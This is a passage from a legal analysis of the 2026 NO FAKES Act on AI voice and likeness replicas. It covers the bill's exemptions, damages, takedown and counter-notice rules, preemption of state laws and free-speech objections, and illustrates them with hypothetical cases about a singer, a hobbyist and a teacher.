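Like California's statute, the bill exempts news, public affairs and sports coverage. It also exempts commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody. Documentaries and biographical works are exempt, even if partly fictional, unless the replica creates a false impression that the person took part. The bill also exempts fleeting or negligible uses and relevant advertisements for exempt works. Libraries and nonprofit educational institutions have separate protection. The exemptions for news, parody and similar uses do not apply to sexually explicit replicas.

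The hobbyist's song fits this list only if it is commentary or parody. In California he could argue that his new melody and words had transformed the singer's voice into something of his own. The federal bill has no test for transformation, so he would have to rely directly on the First Amendment. Labeling the song as AI-made would not protect him, because the bill rules out disclaimers as a defense. On this point the bill is stricter than Washington's law, which covers only replicas likely to deceive.

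### What a violation would cost

Suppose the session singer sues over both uses of her voice. The hobbyist would owe $5,000 for his song, however many people heard it, because the bill sets an individual's damages per work. Ten songs would cost him $50,000. The furniture shop, as a company that is not an online service, would owe $25,000 for its commercial if it knew about the clone. If her actual losses plus the defendant's profits came to more, she could claim that total instead.

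For a plaintiff with little provable loss, the bill's statutory damages are far better than California's minimum of $750. She would also recover reasonable legal fees if she won, and would pay the other side's only if the court found that she had sued in bad faith, whereas California makes the loser pay. The bill gives her three years to sue from when she discovered the violation, or should have, while New York gives her one year. Willful violations can also bring punitive damages.

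The website hosting the song owes nothing if it complies with the takedown rules. If it leaves the song up after a valid notice, the amount depends on its general conduct:

- A platform that has made a good-faith effort to meet its obligations owes $25,000 per work.
- A platform that has not owes $5,000 for each unauthorized display, copy, transmission and instance of availability, up to $750,000 per work.

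Damages reach the $750,000 cap after 150 of these events, at $5,000 each. If courts count each play as a transmission, a single upload could reach the cap after 150 plays. Plays before the notice probably would not count, because the platform is not yet liable.

At the bottom of the scale, a careless platform with only four countable plays would owe $20,000, less than the $25,000 a careful one would owe. This looks like a drafting accident and would rarely matter for a popular song. A platform that has registered an agent to receive complaints and reasonably believed the material was not a replica would owe only actual damages.

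### Taking a replica down

The takedown system comes mainly from the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), the 1998 law under which copyright owners ask platforms to remove infringing material. The singer would send the site's registered agent a signed notice that identifies her and the song and states that she believes in good faith that the song is unauthorized and not exempt. The site would have to remove it as soon as technologically and practically feasible.

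Sites built around users' uploads would also have to remove later uploads that match the song's "digital fingerprint", a code that identifies a particular file or piece of material. The DMCA does not impose this duty. The requirement would give performers part of the "notice and stay down" system that SAG-AFTRA requested in 2024. But each platform would choose its own fingerprinting method, and the simplest kind fails to recognize a file after even a small edit. Platforms would have no other duty to search for replicas.

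The 2026 bill was the first version to let uploaders contest a removal. Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026) calls this the most significant change and says the procedure is modeled on the DMCA. The differences mostly favor the person who complained:

- The complainant can sign electronically. The uploader needs a physical signature that a notary has witnessed in person.
- The DMCA gives a platform a reason to restore the material within 14 business days, because doing so protects it from claims by the uploader. Under the bill, restoration is the platform's choice, and it must wait at least 14 days.

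Mohr told a House subcommittee in *SIIA Written Testimony*, on behalf of the software industry, that platforms should not have to judge whether infringement claims have merit. The bill does not require them to judge disputes, but this lets a cautious platform leave the material down.

Either side faces a penalty of at least $25,000 for a knowing and material misrepresentation, which includes failing to consider the exemptions in good faith. The hobbyist's penalty for a false counter-notice could be five times the liability for the song.

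If a singer doesn't know who posted an AI replica of her, the bill would let her ask a court clerk for a subpoena ordering the platform to identify the person. As under the DMCA, she could do this without first filing a lawsuit. She would have to swear that she will use the information only to protect her rights under the bill.

The bill also exempts its own claims from Section 230 by classifying itself as a law "pertaining to intellectual property". Congress, unlike the states that tried the same label, can decide what Section 230 covers. The singer could therefore sue a platform in California under the federal law, but CCBill would still block her state claim there because the label applies only to the federal right.

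### Which state laws would survive

The preemption clause displaces state claims that protect a person's voice and visual likeness "in connection with a digital replica" when the replica is in "an expressive work". Sheffner sought this scope for the film industry in 2024. State law would still apply in full to replicas outside expressive works, presumably including those in most advertisements. But the bill does not define "expressive work", so lawyers could dispute whether the term covers, for example, a furniture commercial with an original song.

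The Act's exceptions to preemption are broad. States keep any statute or common-law claim "in existence, as of January 2, 2025, regarding a digital replica", and any claim that existed on that date against suppliers of cloning tools. They may also keep or pass statutes that specifically regulate sexually explicit or election-related replicas.

Donaldson concludes that the ELVIS Act would remain in force under the bill. California's two replica laws should too, because they took effect on 1 January 2025, one day before the cutoff. Montana's law and Washington's amendments came after it, so the bill would displace them where they cover expressive works and no other exception applies.

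New York is a harder case because its main privacy statute dates from 1903, but Judge Oetken applied it to AI voice clones only in 2025. A defendant could argue that no such claim existed on the cutoff date, but it probably did, since Oetken interpreted words already in the statute and New York's highest court had accepted a computer-generated image as a "portrait" in 2018. The legislature also removed the deception requirement from the state's law on dead performers in December 2025, so a court might have to revive that requirement for expressive works.

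The Act would keep existing state protections, including those stronger than the federal right, but would bar most states from adding new ones for expressive works. A Tennessee singer could use both state and federal law, while a singer in a state that had waited to legislate would have only the federal law and any older claims her state recognized. This differs from both the single national rule that Harleston asked for and the minimum standard that the Copyright Office recommended.

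### How far the bill follows Adobe

Adobe's proposal covered imitation of style and likeness only when it was intentional and for commercial gain, as McKay notes in *Adobe Proposes New FAIR Act to Protect Artists in Age of AI*.

The bill keeps the protection of likeness in Adobe's proposal but drops its protection of style and both of its conditions. A defendant must know that a replica is unauthorized, but need not intend to pass it off as the real person or make money from it. The bill can therefore cover a deepfake of a classmate, which Adobe's proposal would have missed, and it comes closer to the right for "everybody" that Rao promised.

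On other points Adobe got much of what it wanted. Victims could collect fixed damages, as Rao had asked. The narrow rule for tools would protect the makers of general image software without relying on contracts between them and their users.

The NO FAKES Act would not help an illustrator against a stranger who sells pictures in her style, unless the pictures also contain a realistic replica of her or someone whose rights she holds. *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2026) lists many endorsers, including OpenAI and IBM, but not Adobe.

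## Whether state law is a sound model

Few critics of the NO FAKES Act deny that AI replicas can hurt people. *Tell Congress* (2026), an appeal by the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, even faults the bill for not targeting the "real privacy harms". The critics doubt that a right the states developed mostly for advertising should govern songs, films and social media posts across the country.

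### Whether people already have a remedy

In April 2024 Ramsey told senators that state publicity laws and the federal false endorsement claim "can often provide a remedy" for digital replicas. One of her examples was a dental-plan advertisement that used an AI version of Tom Hanks without his consent. Hanks would have a good claim under both state and federal law. But she also mentioned a robocall that imitated President Biden's voice to spread election disinformation, and teenagers who shared fake nude images of their classmates. Nobody was selling anything in those cases, so a false endorsement claim would probably fail, and so would a publicity claim in a state whose law covers only uses in advertising or trade.

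The state laws she cited for this point were all California's, which are among the strongest. She commended Congress for asking whether existing law was enough, and she did not conclude that Congress should do nothing.

The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, relies more heavily on existing law. It points out that most states already recognize a right of publicity, and that the law can punish AI-made fraud and defamation like any other kind. RIAA's *Senate & House Reintroduce Bill to Combat AI Deepfakes* replies that the bill would protect every American, "not just celebrities and other prominent figures". FIRE has the stronger argument about who is protected, since most states already let ordinary people sue. Its argument is weaker on what a lawsuit costs and can achieve.

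Suppose someone posts a realistic AI video of a schoolteacher insulting her pupils. She is not famous, and the poster makes no money from it. If viewers believe the video, she can sue the poster for defamation. New York's publicity statute would not help her, and in a state with no statute, a common-law claim could easily cost more than she recovered. She most wants the video taken down, but Section 230 shields the platform from her defamation claim. Under the NO FAKES Act, she could send the platform a takedown notice without hiring a lawyer.

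Congress has already addressed the classmates' problem with the Take It Down Act of 2025, which Senator Cruz sponsored. The act makes it a crime to publish real or AI-made sexually explicit images of people without their consent, and it requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. It does not help the teacher, so the remaining need is greatest among people like her.

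Inserra (2026), writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects in *NO FAKES, Real Censorship* that the bill's rule on legal fees favors plaintiffs. The rule might lead a lawyer to take the teacher's case, but also a blameless hobbyist to settle.

### Why advertising is easier to regulate

As Ramsey explained, the First Amendment does not prevent the government from banning fraud, misleading advertising, obscenity and child pornography. It partially protects truthful speech that only proposes a sale. A law restricting such speech must pass intermediate scrutiny, meaning it must directly advance a substantial government interest and restrict no more speech than necessary.

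Films, songs, video games and news reports have full First Amendment protection, even when sold for profit. A law that restricts them because of their content must usually pass strict scrutiny. The government has to show a compelling interest and must choose a less restrictive law if one would work.

In the session singer's two cases, the furniture shop's commercial is advertising, and probably misleading if listeners recognize her, while the hobbyist's free song is fully protected speech. Publicity law's success against commercials is therefore poor evidence that it can constitutionally reach the song. FIRE similarly says that states traditionally limited the right to "overtly commercial contexts, such as advertising or merchandising" and that the bill "breaks that guardrail".

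Zacchini won a publicity claim against a news broadcaster, and the common law of California and Missouri covers some uses with no commercial purpose. Courts have also applied publicity law to drawings and video games, but they have never agreed on how to weigh it against free speech. Ramsey counted at least five different tests. The Supreme Court could have addressed the question in Vidal v. Elster (2024), which concerned a ban on registering a living person's name as a trademark without consent. It upheld the ban on narrow grounds and did not settle how to weigh publicity rights against free speech.

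A defender of the bill could answer that copyright also restricts songs and films, and that the Supreme Court has twice declined to apply heightened scrutiny to copyright laws. The bill calls its new right intellectual property, so perhaps courts should treat it the same way. Ramsey thought those cases were special because copyright leaves ideas and facts free to use, has a broad fair use defense, and is mentioned in the Constitution. She suggested adding a fair use defense to the NO FAKES Act, but the 2026 bill does not have one.

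### Separate claims for separate harms

Ramsey thought the 2023 draft was unconstitutional because it used a single claim against several different harms. She recommended that Congress consider separate claims for deceptive impersonation, sexually explicit deepfakes, replicas that take a performer's work, and loss of control over one's identity.

Her reason was practical as well as constitutional, because the harms call for different rules. A label saying that a recording is AI-made can correct a deception, but it does not help a woman shown in a fake sex video. Dead performers can no longer lose work, so a claim that protects livelihoods should end at death. Federal trademark law already separates harms in this way, with one claim for confusing buyers and another for weakening a famous mark. She expected a narrow law against deceptive impersonation to survive strict scrutiny, and thought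 a law against replacing living performers would probably be constitutional under Zacchini.

The 2026 bill follows some of this advice. It has stricter rules for sexually explicit replicas and deceptive documentaries, and it lets uploaders contest a removal, which she considered essential. But it has one main claim for every kind of replica. A hobbyist who clearly labels his song could be liable even though he deceives no one. The government could defend that result only as protecting the singer's livelihood or her control over her voice, and the bill does not require proof of harm to either.

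### What courts did with state deepfake laws

Judges have struck down some state laws on AI fakes. In 2024 Christopher Kohls posted a mock campaign advertisement that used an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice to ridicule her candidacy. California then passed AB 2839, which banned knowingly distributing certain deceptive election material and required a label on parody. Kohls sued, and in Kohls v. Bonta, Judge John Mendez of the federal trial court in Sacramento applied strict scrutiny and blocked most of the law that October. He struck it down in August 2025. He also ruled that Section 230 barred a companion law, AB 2655, which required large platforms to block or label such material. FIRE's *News Archive* reports that a Texas appeals court also found a law limiting AI in election advertisements unconstitutional.

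These rulings help the critics, because Mendez gave a realistic AI parody the full protection of political speech. AB 2839 was also narrower than the NO FAKES Act in one respect, since it covered only material that would deceive a reasonable person. But part of Mendez's reasoning favors the bill's supporters. He listed privacy and defamation claims among the less restrictive ways to protect people from fakes, and publicity law began as a kind of privacy claim. The NO FAKES Act likewise lets the person in the fake sue, and it exempts satire without requiring a label. Mendez's Section 230 ruling would not help a challenger, because the bill exempts claims brought under it from Section 230.

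A court could well uphold the bill as it applies to deceptive commercials and strike it down as it applies to some songs or political videos.

### Removals that no judge reviews

Most disputes would end with the platform's decision. EFF's *The No Fakes Act Could Silence Satire, Commentary, and News* describes a joint letter against the bill whose signers include the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), FIRE, Public Knowledge and the R Street Institute, which generally favors free markets. These groups disagree about much else. NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, told Roll Call that the bill gives platforms a "dangerous financial incentive" to remove lawful posts. The incentive exists because a platform that keeps up a disputed parody and turns out to be wrong risks at least $25,000, even if it made a good-faith effort to comply, while removing the parody costs it almost nothing.

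Inserra cites an estimate by another industry group that about 1,300 uploads could expose a platform to more than $1 billion. The estimate is based on the maximum of $750,000 per upload, which only a platform that made no good-faith effort could owe. At $25,000 per upload, reaching $1 billion would take 40,000 uploads. He also reports that studies of copyright takedowns have found anywhere from 5 to 70 percent of notices false or improper. That range is too wide to predict how often people would misuse the new system, but even 5 percent would mean many wrongly removed posts on a large site.

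RIAA replies that platforms can avoid liability by removing fakes promptly, and that the new counter-notice protects speech. Critics fear prompt removal, so RIAA partly concedes their point with its first argument. The counter-notice would help more if platforms had to restore a post when the complainant did not sue.

TechFreedom, a technology think tank, responded to an earlier version of the bill in *The NO FAKES Act Threatens Free Speech Online*. It warned that people whose posts disappear may assume they broke the law and avoid similar posts later, since they are "speakers, not scholars of First Amendment law".

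YouTube and TikTok's support for the bill is weak evidence that it is safe for speech, because large platforms can afford to process notices and match uploads. Inserra expects small companies and open-source projects to suffer most. But he overstates the bill's reach when he writes that building a tool capable of making a replica would become illegal. The bill's rule for tools is narrow and usually wouldn't cover an ordinary app for animating photographs.

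### A campaign video under two laws

Spencer Pratt, a former reality-television star who ran for mayor of Los Angeles in 2026, used AI videos of the incumbent, Karen Bass. California's section 3344 exempts the use of a person's voice or likeness in connection with "any political campaign". If Bass sued under that section, Pratt would not have to show that his videos were funny, fair or in good faith. She could still try a common-law claim, but the First Amendment would be a serious obstacle.

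The NO FAKES Act has no exemption for campaigns, and California's exemption would not protect Pratt from a federal claim. An obvious cartoon of Bass would fall outside the bill, which covers only "highly realistic" replicas. For a realistic video, Pratt would need to show that it was "bona fide commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire, or parody" and consistent with the public interest. He might also argue that it was a genuine account of public affairs. He would have a good case if the video was plainly a joke. If it showed Bass saying things she never said and viewers believed she had said them, a court would have to decide whether a candidate's attack on his opponent was sincere criticism.

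Under California's exemption, judges do not have to make that decision, but Bass cannot bring this claim even against a deceptive fake. The exemption is the safer rule for political speech, and the bill would have been better if it had followed state law on this point.

At least one of the bill's sponsors expects it to cover political attacks. According to Inserra, Senator Peter Welch of Vermont argued in committee that the bill was needed to stop an AI advertisement attacking Representative Becca Balint, because the advertisement "was not satire". Welch could be wrong, since the advertisement might still qualify as commentary or criticism, but a campaign deciding whether to publish such a video could not be sure that it would qualify.

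The White House framework that RIAA quotes in support of the bill recommends exceptions for parody, satire, news reporting "and other expressive works protected by the First Amendment". The bill's exceptions include no such catch-all. Adding one would cover cases that Congress did not foresee, but ordinary people could not tell from it what they may post. TechFreedom also warns that clauses preserving First Amendment rights rarely save laws that infringe those rights. California's campaign exemption is clearer because it names a whole category of speech.

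Roll Call reports that four senators, including Mike Lee and Cruz, raised concerns, mostly about free speech, when the committee approved the bill in June. On 30 September Blackburn asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block, and Cruz objected. Raw Story, relying on Politico, reports that he asked whether the AI images and videos that President Trump shares, or satire from The Onion, could break the law.

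Blackburn replied that the bill did not threaten free speech and compared its targets to scams that would be illegal offline. That does not answer Cruz, because the First Amendment does not protect fraud, and the bill also covers replicas that defraud no one. The satire exemption would usually protect The Onion, but it may be unclear which of the president's videos are satire, as with Pratt's. Coons called the bill the "most baked, ready-to-go" AI bill in Congress, pointing to its hearings and committee work. Cruz, who had voted for it in committee, said he was happy to work with Blackburn but objected "at least as of now".

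### A single rule or a national minimum

Ramsey wanted the federal law to displace similar state laws entirely, in order to protect free speech. A documentary maker who can't tell which state's law or which court's test will apply may cut a lawful scene to be safe. A single rule would also make lawsuits cheaper, which matters most to small businesses, nonprofit groups and independent filmmakers.

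The federal minimum that the Copyright Office preferred suits victims in states with strong laws but does much less for anyone who publishes nationally. Because it would leave stricter state laws in place, a filmmaker would still have to satisfy the strictest one that might apply to her film. Displacing state law only for expressive works, as the film industry requested, would solve her problem without changing the rules for advertisers.

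The bill accepts the scope the film industry wanted but leaves older state laws in force. TikTok has praised it as a "clear, federal standard", while NetChoice complained to Roll Call that it "fails to deliver the uniform national standard its sponsors promised". NetChoice is right, because a filmmaker would still have to check the older state laws alongside the federal one. Blackburn said that America needs "one set of rules for AI", and the bill's main progress toward that goal is that the number of state laws to check would mostly stop growing.

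The bill's cutoff date of 2 January 2025 has little to do with the quality of the state laws it would preserve or preempt. Washington's law would be preempted for expressive works because it came after the cutoff, even though it requires deception and so is the kind of law that Ramsey thought easiest to defend under the First Amendment. Tennessee's law, which has no deception requirement, would survive. States could also keep passing laws on election replicas, the subject on which California lost in Kohls.

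These terms may change in a larger deal. In June, Blackburn's office told Roll Call that she was negotiating with the White House on a package that would combine the bill with child-safety measures and limited preemption of state AI laws. Raw Story reports that Cruz later told Trump the package had no realistic chance of passing the Senate.

### Keeping control of one's own voice

A right of publicity that people can sell may end up working against them, as Rothman argued in *The Inalienable Right of Publicity* (2012). If a young performer transfers the right in her identity to a manager or record company, the new owner can decide how she appears in public and stop her from using her own voice or face. A broad enough license has nearly the same effect. Rothman repeated the warning to a House subcommittee in February 2024, when Congress was considering its first bills on AI replicas.

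Ramsey agreed and added that licensing can also harm the public, because listeners can mistake an authorized clone for the real person as easily as an unauthorized one. To show the danger of relying on contracts alone, she cited "Joan Is Awful", an episode of the television series *Black Mirror*. In it, a woman discovers that her streaming service has turned her life into a show, which she had agreed to by accepting its terms and conditions.

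Supporters of transferable rights can reply that performers want to earn money from their replicas, and that a company will pay more for secure control. This was the commercial logic of Haelan v. Topps. The 2026 bill's ban on lifetime sales and its limits on licenses address much of Rothman's criticism. Joan's contract would probably fail, since a streaming service's general terms are unlikely to describe the intended uses specifically enough.

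A singer with a recording contract has less protection. If she grants her label an exclusive license, she may need its permission to use a clone of her own voice, for instance to narrate an audiobook in another language. Under the U.S. Senate bill as introduced, a license written for more than ten years would remain valid for its first ten years and then expire, while the rest of the contract continued. A singer who still owed the label several albums would then have to negotiate a new license with a company that already controls much of her career.

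The bill also leaves many older state rights in place, which complicates this further. Tennessee's statute makes the right in a person's name, voice and likeness freely assignable, so a singer there could sell her state right to a company even though she could not sell her federal one. The company would then need her permission to authorize a replica, because she would still hold the federal right, and she would probably need the company's permission to authorize one in Tennessee.
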